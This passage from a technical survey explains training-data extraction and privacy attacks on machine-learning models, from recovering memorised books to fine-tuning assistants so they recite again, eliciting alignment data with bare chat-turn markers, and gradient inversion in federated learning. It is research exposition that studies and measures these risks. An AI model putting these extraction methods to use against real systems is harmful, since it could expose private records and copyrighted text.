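Someone with the weights can compute p in one forward pass. They feed in the whole passage, and the model outputs the probability of every possible next token at each position, which gives all 50 factors of p. A tester who sees only generated text would have to estimate p by sending the same prefix hundreds or thousands of times and counting the matches.

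Suppose that the model gives each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 90%. Then p = 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%, so the full suffix appears in roughly one attempt in 200, even though the model is nearly sure of every token. For 100 such tokens, p is only 0.003%. The number of attempts n that gives a chance q of at least one success is

n ≥ log(1 − q) / log(1 − p)

For a 95% chance in the 50-token example, n is just under 600.

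The negative logarithm of p is the sum of the losses on the suffix's tokens, so extraction and membership inference start from the same quantity. However, the results of the two attacks showed no correlation in the experiments with GPT-2 models.

Both tests require the passage itself. A developer auditing a model has it, and so does a novelist checking whether a model has memorised a book. An attacker who wants to read a stranger's medical record has neither the right prefix nor the suffix to compare with the output. Even if the record appeared among a thousand outputs, the attacker might not recognise it, although Hayes and colleagues note that an attacker can check a credit card number by other means. A high extraction rate on known text shows that the model has memorised that text, but finding unknown text generally takes a different procedure.

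### How much of a book a model holds

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues applied probabilistic extraction to whole books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025, later revised). They tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. They drew 100 of the books at random and chose the other 100 by hand, including bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

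They moved a window of 100 tokens through each book, ten characters at a time, and computed the probability of the last 50 tokens (the suffix) given the first 50. A suffix counted as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters in at least one extracted suffix.

Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. The exceptions were mainly popular books in the largest models. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, had a coverage of about 96% for the first Harry Potter book and had memorised essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. The table uses stricter thresholds to compare the Harry Potter book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta.

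| Model | Book | Coverage, p ≥ 1% | Coverage, p ≥ 10% | Coverage, p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Sandman Slim | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | Sandman Slim | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | Sandman Slim | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

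All three models were trained on both books. An average over all of Books3 would hide these differences, because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from it. Coverage also depends on prefix length. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. A low score with short prefixes therefore doesn't prove that a text is absent from the weights.

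High coverage doesn't mean that the whole book can be extracted, since the tester supplied half of every window. Cooper and colleagues tried to extract Harry Potter from Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the model only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it continue 50 tokens at a time, with its own output as the next prompt. They used beam search, which keeps only the most probable continuations at each step (eight in this case). The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so their program inserted the next chapter's heading. The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is identical. Most differences were in formatting.

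This attack recovered text from a few words, using about 100 lines of ordinary code. However, Cooper and colleagues call it an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested. The method needs long stretches of almost perfectly memorised text, because each new prompt consists of earlier output. Popular books are also quoted and copied widely, so the same passages may appear many times in the training data. A patient's record that appears only once is much harder to extract.

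### Ruling out coincidence

A model may complete a sentence correctly because the sentence is predictable, so the book experiments included two checks. Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, produced only widely copied quotations from one of the books, such as verses from the King James Bible. Llama models tested on books published after their training produced nothing above the 0.1% threshold except standard copyright notices and popular quotations.

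Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, turned such checks into a formal test. The tester uses the same procedure to score passages from the training data and similar passages that the model has never seen. With N unseen passages and a chosen false-positive rate α, the threshold for flagging a passage is the Kth highest score among the unseen passages, where K is α(N+1) rounded down. If the unseen passages resemble the training passages closely enough, the chance of wrongly flagging a new unseen passage is at most α.

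The test used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an Allen Institute for AI model whose training data is public, and 5,000 passages from entries written after the model was trained. With 10-token suffixes, greedy decoding reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, which count as false positives. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The one false positive at 50 tokens turned out to be text that the model had probably seen. Matches are therefore strong evidence of memorisation at 50 tokens but weak evidence at 10.

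The unseen passages are newer than the training passages, the same flaw that made several membership benchmarks misleading. Newer passages could be harder to predict, which would understate the false positives. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that matching the two sets is always a best effort. The problem matters less for exact 50-token matches, which were almost absent from the newer passages.

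To measure memorisation of single books, they compared each one with a recent book by the same author. They removed quotations from older works, then set the threshold at the probability of the recent book's most probable 50-token suffix. For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds lay between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, far below the 0.1% of the earlier experiments. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But for a 95% chance of extracting a suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹, an attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 attempts per passage and the same chance of success, an attacker could extract only 12.3% of the book word for word.

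Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling text *extractably memorised* only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and can be extracted in a realistic number of attempts.

### Almost the same words

Exact matching misses copies with a changed comma or a different spelling. Adding up the probabilities of all such variants is impossible in practice, because a 50-token suffix with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has more than a trillion variants with at most two replaced tokens. Estimating their total probability by sampling can take about 100,000 attempts per passage.

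*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs less computation. The algorithm keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at every step. It then selects the final continuations within five edits of the true suffix, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one token, and sums their exact probabilities. The sum is a lower bound because the search may have dropped other close variants. The method takes about as much computation as 20 attempts. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the exact suffix had a probability of 14.3% in a Llama 1 model, and including close variants raised the total to at least 71.6%.

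On 10,000 Wikipedia passages, the share that OLMo 2 32B would reproduce depended heavily on the test:

| Test | Exact suffix | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Beam search, total probability at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The standard test thus found less than a quarter of what the broadest test did. Rates for passages the model had not seen stayed near zero, so the extra matches were not just coincidences. The gap can also grow with model size. For *The Great Gatsby*, 76 passages in Llama 2 7B and 1,606 in Llama 2 70B passed the 0.1% threshold only when the researchers counted close variants. For 1,289 of those 1,606, the exact suffix had zero probability when the model chose among its 40 most probable tokens.

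### Models trained to answer questions

All these tests use base models, which continue a given text. Developers usually train these models further to act as assistants, which rarely recite training text. *Retracing the Past* (2025) reports that earlier attacks on aligned open-weight models extracted 50 exact tokens in at most about 1.4% of cases. A newer attack that combines confusing inputs with fine-tuning did so in 2.8% to 6.0% of cases.

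Someone with the weights can also fine-tune a private copy of an assistant model to make it recite training text again. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned three commercial-scale models to expand plot summaries into prose, then gave them summaries of books held out from this fine-tuning. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. They also tested Llama 3.1 405B, for which Meta released both the base model and the assistant. The base model recited readily and the assistant hardly at all, but fine-tuning the assistant on Haruki Murakami's novels restored most of the recitation, even for books by other authors.

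In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026), A. Feder Cooper, who led the book experiments, disputes the headline percentages because the measure counts any match of five words. Liu and colleagues generated 100 outputs for each excerpt, about 100 times as much text as the book, and counted a match anywhere in the book. The summaries in the prompts could also leak wording. Liu and colleagues removed five-word phrases that appeared in the prompt, and in the two comparisons they report with unrelated books, chance matches were well below their results. Neither comparison shows what happens with summaries of a book the model has never seen, which is needed to measure leaks from the prompt.

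Their own breakdown supports part of the objection. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 76.6% of the words counted as reproduced were in matches of only five to nine words, and 5.6% were in matches of 50 words or more. But for Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, matches of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of the book, and the longest match for any book exceeded 460 words. Cooper accepts the long matches as genuine extraction. Fine-tuning can clearly make a model reproduce memorised text, though it isn't known how much of a typical book can be recovered this way. An owner who releases weights therefore can't rely on the assistant's refusals to protect the training data.

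### Getting a model to write its own training questions

The data used to turn a base model into an assistant can be valuable in itself. It includes questions with example answers for supervised fine-tuning, and problems with checkable solutions for reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) found a way to get a model to output this data without knowing any of it beforehand.

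Assistants receive each conversation in a fixed format, with special markers that show where the user's and assistant's turns begin. Developers typically introduce these markers only in the later stages of training, so the model associates them with the data from those stages. Barbero and colleagues gave the model only the markers that open a user's turn, and it wrote a user's question and usually an answer. They repeated this a million times with OLMo 2 13B. The attack requires control over the raw input, which someone with the weights has but a customer of a commercial chatbot normally doesn't.

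Barbero and colleagues then looked for the nearest match to each output among the 939,000 examples of OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning data. When they compared the texts by their characters, they found almost no matches above a similarity of 0.9, a common threshold. In one case, the model had reproduced a multiple-choice problem with the same question, correct answer and working, but had changed most of the wrong options, so the similarity was only about 0.70. They therefore compared embeddings of the texts, which are similar when the meanings are similar, and the same pair scored 0.986. Using an embedding threshold of 0.95, they estimate that character matching had undercounted the extracted data at least tenfold.

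To test whether the outputs were useful, they filtered them with Google's Gemini 2.5 and fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 of them. They compared this model with OLMo 2 7B fine-tuned on the original data.

| Benchmark | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
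| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 59.5% | 59.2% |
| Following instructions (IFE) | 66.2% | 50.3% |

The extracted data did about as well overall, except at following precise instructions, probably because the outputs contained too few examples of this. The method also worked on reinforcement learning data. Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B reproduced some training problems word for word, which surprised the researchers because reinforcement learning doesn't directly train a model to predict the problems. In a separate test, they trained a model with 57,000 problems, elicited 57,000 replacements from it, and trained a second model on those. The second model performed about as well as the first on four maths benchmarks.

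### Does similar text count as extraction?

Barbero and colleagues deliberately count text as training data if it has the same meaning as text the model was trained on. This makes sense if a company wants to protect its recipe for a good assistant, because a maths problem with different wrong options teaches a model much the same thing. Someone who collects such problems has taken something valuable, even if no line matches the original exactly.

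The details that an embedding may overlook are often the sensitive ones in private records. Two clinical notes can describe the same illness in similar language and differ only in the patient's name, the date and a test result. An output that gets all three wrong might still score as highly similar to a real note while revealing nothing about the patient.

A high score also doesn't prove memorisation. A model that has learned to write school maths problems will produce some that resemble its training problems, particularly when it was trained on hundreds of thousands of them. Even when the prompt contained only the start-of-text marker, outputs had an average similarity of 0.857 to their nearest training example, compared with 0.892 with the user's marker. It would help to compare the outputs with unseen text, as Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues propose. If the outputs were as close to a similar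 dataset that the model had never seen, the similarity would reflect general skill. Good performance by the second model doesn't prove memorisation either, since developers often train one model on another's outputs and get good results without recovering any original example.

So the tenfold undercount is a good estimate of how much useful, closely related material character matching misses, but it doesn't reliably indicate how many private records an attacker could read. The outputs that match word for word are evidence of extraction in the strict sense, but the researchers could identify them only because OLMo 2's training data is public. An attacker without that data would not know which of the million outputs were real training text.

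### Choosing substitutes from the difference in weights

An attacker who has both a base model and its fine-tuned version can subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights to get the sum of all the fine-tuning steps. The SELECT method, which Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) present in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, uses this difference to search public text for a substitute for the fine-tuning data.

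Let θ₀ be the base weights and θ_f the fine-tuned ones. Ideally, the attacker would find the dataset that turns θ₀ into θ_f, but checking every candidate dataset would take a training run. SELECT uses a shortcut. Training on a text x pushes the weights in the direction −∇ℓ(x; θ₀), so the attacker looks for a set B of public texts whose combined push points towards θ_f:

maximise over B: Σ −∇ℓ(x; θ₀) · (θ_f − θ₀), summed over the texts x in B

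(The paper omits the minus sign.) Maximizing the sum as written would select the texts with the highest individual scores, which tend to be near-duplicates. SELECT therefore builds the set greedily, adding at each step the text that best improves the direction of the total.

Suppose a model has two weights and fine-tuning moved both by the same amount, in the direction (1, 1). Two nearly identical texts would each push the weights by (3, 1), and a third text would push them by (1, 2). The near-duplicates have the highest individual scores, 4 each, compared with 3 for the third text, but together they push the weights by (6, 2), mostly along the first weight. Combining one of them with the third text gives (4, 3), which is much closer to the direction (1, 1).

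In full, the method works as follows:

1. Collect a pool of public texts. If the fine-tuned model is a classifier, use it to label them.
2. Compute each text's gradient for the last layer only, and compress it to 4,096 numbers by a random projection that roughly preserves the scores.
3. Repeat this at several points on the line between θ₀ and θ_f, because gradients change during training.
4. Add texts greedily until the set is large enough.
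5. Train the base model on the selected texts.

Morris and colleagues selected 1,000 texts from a pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. They tested three classifiers based on GPT-2, for news articles (AG News), encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) and film reviews (IMDB). They also tested two Llama 3.2 models fine-tuned on web documents, for which they report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction.

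| Task and measure | Random public texts | SELECT | Real fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, accuracy | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBpedia, accuracy | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB, accuracy | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, perplexity | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

The real data had 10,000 examples, ten times as many as SELECT chose. On AG News, SELECT closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between random texts and real data, but on the other two classification tasks it remained far behind the real data. For the smaller Llama model, choosing the texts with the lowest perplexity worked almost as well (2.63), so the difference in weights added little there. The evaluation also helped the attacker somewhat, because the researchers trained on the selected texts for 100 epochs and kept the version that did best on a validation set, which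 an attacker without any real data wouldn't have.

SELECT finds useful substitutes for the private records but doesn't recover them. It can only choose from the attacker's pool, which in the main experiments contained none of the fine-tuning data. The selected texts weren't much closer to the real ones than random passages were. On a measure of the distance between two collections of texts, random passages scored 1.11 for AG News and SELECT's passages scored 1.07. In another test of the same measure, a selection made up entirely of real training examples scored 0.685. For the Llama models, selection barely changed the distance.

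Morris and colleagues suggest, however, that an attacker may be able to locate private examples that have leaked into the public pool. When they mixed real examples into the pool, the selected set became more similar to the fine-tuning data as the share of real examples rose from about 10% to 90%. Some of this improvement was inevitable, because even random picks contain more real examples when the pool does.

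### Amplifying what fine-tuning changed

Comparing what the two models write can reveal actual content. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, generate text from a combination of the fine-tuned model's token probabilities, p_ft, and the base model's, p_base:

score(token) = (1 + β) log p_ft(token) − β log p_base(token)

With β = 1, the combined probability is proportional to p_ft²/p_base. If the fine-tuned model gives two words a probability of 0.3 each, but the base model gave them 0.4 and 0.1, the second word becomes four times as likely as the first. The formula favors the second word because fine-tuning raised its probability. As in LoRA-Leak, the base model serves as a ready-made reference, but here the attacker needs no candidate text. The method starts from an empty prompt or a single word such as "The", without the assistant's usual format.

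The researchers tested it on 20 models fine-tuned on artificial documents that repeated invented facts, for example about a drug approval. They generated 50 texts from each model. One language model summarised these texts, and another graded the summary from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or more meant that the summary contained at least two specific facts, such as exact names or numbers. The method averaged 4 or more on 16 of the 20 models. An earlier method based on differences in activations averaged 2.42 and mostly revealed only the general topic. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) instead trains an adapter that lets a fine-tuned model describe in words how it has changed.

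The generated texts also repeatedly mentioned Dr. Elena Rodriguez. The language model that wrote the artificial training documents had invented her and used her as an expert on several unrelated subjects. She appeared in 25% to 56% of the training documents on four of the five subjects. On the fifth, baking, she appeared in only 0.5% of the documents but 49% of the outputs, which the researchers treat as an anomaly.

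These experiments come closer than SELECT to recovering private fine-tuning data, and a hospital that receives another hospital's adapter has everything needed to run the method. But the recovered facts were the central theme of each dataset, repeated across many documents. In clinical notes, the equivalent would be a standard phrase or the name of a doctor who signs many of them. The experiments do not test whether the method could recover a detail from a single patient's note.

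## Reconstructing training examples from shared gradients

A single update in federated learning may reflect only a handful of training records, whereas a finished model reflects all of them. The server receives these updates throughout training and can calculate a client's records exactly from some of them.

### One round of training

In each round, the server sends the current weights θ to the clients and averages the updates they return. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions. In FedSGD, a client returns the gradient of the average loss over a batch of its records. In FedAvg, it takes several local training steps and returns the total change in the weights. In both, the server knows the architecture, the loss function and the weights it sent out, and it sees each client's update unless secure aggregation hides it. It can therefore test any guess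 about a client's batch by computing the update the guess would produce and comparing it with the one the client returned.

### The leak in a linear layer

A linear layer, also called fully connected, computes z = Wx + b. Its input is x, W holds one row of weights for each unit, and b holds one bias per unit. Let δᵢ be the rate at which the loss changes as unit i's result zᵢ moves. Since zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ, a small change in Wᵢⱼ moves zᵢ by xⱼ times as much, while a change in bᵢ moves it by the same amount. The chain rule then gives

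∂ℓ/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢxⱼ and ∂ℓ/∂bᵢ = δᵢ

For the whole layer, the weight gradient is δxᵀ and the bias gradient is δ. Row i of the weight gradient is x multiplied by δᵢ, so dividing it by entry i of the bias gradient gives x, provided δᵢ isn't zero. If this is the network's first layer, x is the client's record. Balle and colleagues' attack on logistic regression used the same division, but the attacker had to know every other training record first. A server that receives the gradient of a single record needs no other data.

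Suppose a patient's record is x = (2, 5) and the layer has two units with δ = (0.5, −0.1). Either row is enough to recover the record, as the first half of the table shows. Now suppose the batch also contains a second patient's record, x′ = (4, 1), with δ′ = (0.3, 0). The second entry of δ′ is zero because unit 2 is a ReLU unit that is off for this patient. The client averages the two gradients, which gives the second half of the table.

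| Batch | Unit | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 1 | (1.0, 2.5) | 0.5 | (2, 5) |
| First patient | 2 | (−0.2, −0.5) | −0.1 | (2, 5) |
| Both patients | 1 | (1.1, 1.4) | 0.4 | (2.75, 3.5) |
| Both patients | 2 | (−0.1, −0.25) | −0.05 | (2, 5) |

With both patients in the batch, unit 1 returns a mixture of five-eighths of the first record and three-eighths of the second. The proportions always add to one, but they can be negative. If δ′ for unit 1 were −0.3, the ratio would be (−1, 11), which is unlike either patient's record. Unit 2 still returns the first record exactly, because only that patient activates it.

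### Searching for a matching gradient

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, showed that a server can attack a whole network without analysing its layers. At the time, many people thought that gradients were safe to share. The server starts with a random input x′ and a random label y′, and adjusts both by gradient descent to reduce

‖∇ℓ(θ; x′, y′) − g‖²

where g is the gradient that the client sent. This reverses ordinary training, since the data change while the weights stay fixed. In systems without a central server, where participants exchange gradients directly, any participant can attack its neighbours in this way.

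Zhu and colleagues recovered photographs, faces and digits with only a few wrong pixels. For text, they searched for embeddings and matched each one to the token with the nearest embedding. After 30 iterations, they had recovered most of the wording of three sentences from a conference website.

The experiments used networks with random weights, and the image networks were altered to suit the attack. Because the search needs second derivatives, the ReLU units were replaced with smooth ones and the strides, the jumps a convolutional network makes as it moves across an image, were removed. Larger batches also slowed the search, because the records in a batch produce the same gradient in any order, which leaves many equally good solutions. Adjusting one record at a time helped, but larger batches still took more iterations.

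The search sometimes settled on the wrong label. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) found in *iDLG* that the server can read a single record's label directly from the gradient. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the derivative with respect to a class's score is the predicted probability p for a wrong class and p − 1 for the correct one, so only the correct class has a negative derivative. If the last layer has biases, their gradient consists of these derivatives.

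### Subtracting one record at a time

Closed-form attacks calculate records from formulas like the ratio above. Many of them can recover a record only if it activates a unit that no other record in the batch activates. A ReLU unit is active on one side of a flat boundary in the input space, so it can isolate a record at the outer edge of the batch but not one surrounded by others.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, overcome this limit by subtracting each recovered record's contribution from the gradients. In the example with two patients, the server recovers (2, 5) from unit 2. It runs this record through its own copy of the model and finds that the record contributed (0.5, 1.25) to unit 1's weight gradient and 0.25 to its bias gradient. Subtracting these leaves (0.6, 0.15) and 0.15, and dividing the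 first by the second gives (4, 1), the second patient's record. In a larger batch, each subtraction can leave another record alone on some unit, where the server can recover it in the same way.

The idea comes from LT codes, which protect a message against lost data by sending many combinations of its parts. The receiver finds a combination with only one unknown part, solves for that part, removes it from the other combinations and repeats.

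To subtract a record, the server needs its label and must be sure that the ratio isn't a mixture. It tries every label and checks whether the resulting bias gradient matches the one it observed. If no label fits, it rejects the candidate. This check is especially useful for tables of numbers. As Diana and colleagues point out, people can often recognise a garbled photograph, but a wrong row in a table may look perfectly plausible. (Their own attack solves this problem with a server that alters the model.)

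Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested the attack on a network with two fully connected layers and 1,000 ReLU units. The table shows the average share of each batch that an honest-but-curious server recovered.

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
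| Smartphone motion data | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

Of the eight datasets tested, only ImageNet and CIFAR-100 stayed above 90% at a batch size of 128, and the abstract highlights the ImageNet results. For comparison, the paper reports that SPEAR, an earlier passive attack that combines ReLU zeros with the low rank of the gradient matrix, recovered batches of up to about 25 ImageNet-scale images. Its successor, SPEAR++, reached about 65 records on a layer of the same width.

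The sharp drop occurs because the process needs units that very few records activate. If each record had a 50% chance of activating each unit, the probability that a given unit isolated one record out of 100 would be about 10⁻²⁸. In practice, some units respond weakly to the average image and fire only for unusual ones. The attack exposes these unusual images first, and LiRA also works best on unusual records. In one batch of 256 images, the reconstruction attack found 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 images in successive passes, then stalled with 195 left.

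### Testing tokens against a subspace

Text is made of discrete tokens, which makes one kind of attack easier. A server can test every token in a model's vocabulary, whereas it could never test every possible image patch. *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) uses this to recover whole batches of text.

A transformer first turns each token into an embedding, a vector of d numbers. Let Z be the matrix of these embeddings, with one row for each of the b tokens in the batch. The first attention layer multiplies Z by several weight matrices, including the query weights W_Q, to get Q = ZW_Q. The gradient for these weights is

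∂ℓ/∂W_Q = Zᵀ (∂ℓ/∂Q)

This is the batch version of δxᵀ. Each column of the gradient is a weighted sum of the token embeddings, so every column lies in the subspace the embeddings span. If the batch has fewer tokens than the embeddings have dimensions (b < d) and ∂ℓ/∂Q has full rank, the columns span exactly that subspace. The embedding of any token in the batch then lies in this subspace, while the embedding of any other token almost certainly doesn't.

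Suppose d = 3 and the batch contains two tokens with embeddings (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). These embeddings span the plane in which the third coordinate is the sum of the first two. The embedding (1, 1, 0) is about 1.15 from this plane, so the server can rule out a token with that embedding. FPLIER's server used the same projection test, which also fails once the records span the whole space.

The full attack has three steps:

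1. Compute the subspace from the first attention layer's gradient.
2. Measure the distance from the subspace to the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, at every position if the embeddings depend on position, and keep the tokens that are close enough.
3. Assemble the surviving tokens into sequences, using the second attention layer's gradient to check each step.

The last step is efficient for decoder models such as GPT-2 because a token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones. The server can start with one token, try every possible next token, and keep those whose second-layer activations lie in the second layer's subspace. In an encoder such as BERT, each token's activations depend on the entire sequence, so the server has to test complete sequences.

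Petrov and colleagues demonstrate the filtering on GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, with a batch of 32 sequences and 391 tokens. Filtering with the first layer's gradient reduced the possible starting tokens from about 50,000 to fewer than 300, and filtering with the second layer's gradient left the correct 32. The table gives the attack's results on short film reviews as ROUGE-1 scores, the percentage overlap in individual words or tokens between the original and the reconstruction.

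| Model | Dimensions | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 100 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

Larger models leak more in this attack because their embeddings have more dimensions for tokens to fill. The attack fails on GPT-2 once the batch has too many tokens, but the same batches don't fill the dimensions available in Llama 2. It recovered a 512-token legal text perfectly from GPT-2. On BERT, it recovered single reviews perfectly, but its score fell to 66.8 for batches of four and 37.1 for batches of eight, as the number of possible sequences grew.

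The attack also worked when the client trained for several steps before sharing its update. In one test, the client made ten passes over 16 reviews in batches of four, or 40 steps, and returned only the final change in GPT-2's weights. The attack scored 95.4. If local training barely changes the embeddings, each step adds another weighted sum of the same vectors, so the total stays close to the subspace they span. A learning rate five times higher reduced the score to 84.2.

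The attack also worked on LoRA adapters, scoring 94 to 95 with an adapter of rank 256. The rank r is the width of the adapter's two thin matrices. The gradient of either matrix reveals at most r directions, so a low-rank adapter may offer some protection. Once a batch has more than r tokens, the server sees only part of the subspace, and the simple test should start to fail.

### Longer texts and imprecise gradients

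*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) targets batches of long texts, where DAGER's test becomes less reliable. An attention layer has several heads with separate query weights, and SOMP scores each token against the gradient of each head. It then builds many candidate sentences using beam search and a language model's fluency scores. It chooses the candidate whose gradient best matches the client's, subtracts that candidate's contribution from the client's gradient, and repeats the process on the remainder. This resembles the subtraction of image records, except that SOMP compares complete gradients and accepts an approximate match.

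SOMP's lead over DAGER was largest on film reviews of up to 512 tokens, which were the hardest texts for both methods. On GPT-J (6 billion parameters) with batches of eight, SOMP scored 88.4 on ROUGE-1 and DAGER scored 69.3. On ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of words, the scores were 73.5 and 39.2. For batches of 16, Li and Li report ROUGE-L scores of 76.4 for SOMP and 31.6 for DAGER, but the values they label ROUGE-L for batches of four and eight are identical to the ROUGE-2 scores in their full results. SOMP still recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128.

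Li and Li's comparison on GPT-2 is harder to interpret. Eight reviews fill all 768 dimensions if they average 96 tokens, and most reviews in this collection are longer. In the original tests, DAGER recovered almost nothing from GPT-2 when batches far exceeded this limit. Li and Li's reimplementation nevertheless scored 68.2 on ROUGE-1, and SOMP scored 87.4. The ranking of the two methods may be right, but another group should repeat the measurement.

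DAGER also depends on precise arithmetic, because it accepts or rejects each token according to a tiny distance. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces this test with a search. It starts from random embeddings and adjusts them until their activations in the first 15 layers lie as close as possible to the subspaces revealed by the gradients. It then replaces each embedding with the nearest token's. The server needs to know the number of sequences and their lengths, but not the labels.

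On Google's decoder Gemma 3 4B, TIGER scored 99.1 on ROUGE-1 for batches of four 16-token sequences. When the client stored its gradients in a common 16-bit format, TIGER still scored 94.5, but DAGER scored zero. Slight random noise also defeated DAGER but not TIGER. A company that tested only DAGER might conclude that its low-precision training was safe, even though TIGER could still recover the text.

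TIGER also made progress on encoders. On EmbeddingGemma, which has 300 million parameters, it scored 60.3 for batches of 16 sequences with 16 tokens each, compared with 23.3 for LAMP, an earlier attack that matches gradients. For a single sequence of 256 tokens, TIGER scored 64.5 on ROUGE-1 but only 26.5 on ROUGE-L, which also accounts for word order. It recovered many of the right words but put them in the wrong order. In a medical note, those words could reveal a diagnosis, but not always whether the patient had it or the doctor had ruled it out.

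### The dispute over images

Attacks on text have improved, but *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) concludes that gradient matching is unlikely to reconstruct images when the model is modern and well tuned, even if the client sends the gradient of a single image. This seems to contradict Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, who recovered nearly all of 128 images.

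Valadi and colleagues gave the attacker several advantages. It knew the labels, the client took only one local step, and the researchers switched off dropout, which randomly disables units during training. They attacked five modern image classifiers, using ImageNet photographs as the training images, at the usual resolution of 224 × 224 pixels. The attacker recovered rough shapes and colours from Swin-T, only traces of colour from ConvNeXt-T and SwinV2-T, and almost nothing from ViT-B/16 and MaxViT-T. Adding a second image to the batch reduced even the Swin-T reconstruction almost entirely to noise.

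Older networks were sometimes vulnerable, depending on how the client ran them. Many contain batch normalisation, which rescales activations by their mean and variance. The network calculates these statistics from the current batch in training mode but uses stored averages in inference mode, which makes the gradient easier to invert. On one version of ResNet-18, a widely used older classifier, the attack failed in training mode but succeeded in inference mode. Another version, which normalises activations before each convolution instead of after, was vulnerable even in training mode. The attack failed on three object detectors in training mode. In inference mode, it recovered faint shapes from only one of them, YOLOv8-nano.

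The stored averages can leak information too. After each step, a client typically sets the new average to 90% of the old one plus 10% of the current batch's mean. If the server sends an average of 2.0 and gets back 2.3 after one step, the batch's mean was 10 × 2.3 − 9 × 2.0 = 5.0. Valadi and colleagues used such exact values to strengthen their attack, so its failures are stronger evidence than a standard attack's failures.

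They also tested whether the failures came from a poor search or from a lack of usable information. They moved gradually from random noise to the true image and checked at each point whether a step towards the image improved the gradient match more than any of ten random steps. For all three detectors in training mode, a random step usually did better, so the search had nothing to guide it. For ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, the step towards the image was almost always the best, yet the full attack still failed. They suspect that many different images match these gradients about equally well.

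The two papers make different assumptions:

| | Valadi and colleagues | Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Gradient matching | Closed form with subtraction |
| Network | Modern classifiers, ResNet-18 and object detectors | Two fully connected layers |
| Weights | Trained, for the modern ImageNet classifiers | Random |
| Mode | Training, with some tests in inference mode | No difference, as there is no batch normalisation |
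| Local steps | One | One |
| Images per update | Mostly one | 64 to 1,024 |
| Labels | Known to the attacker | Recovered by the attacker |

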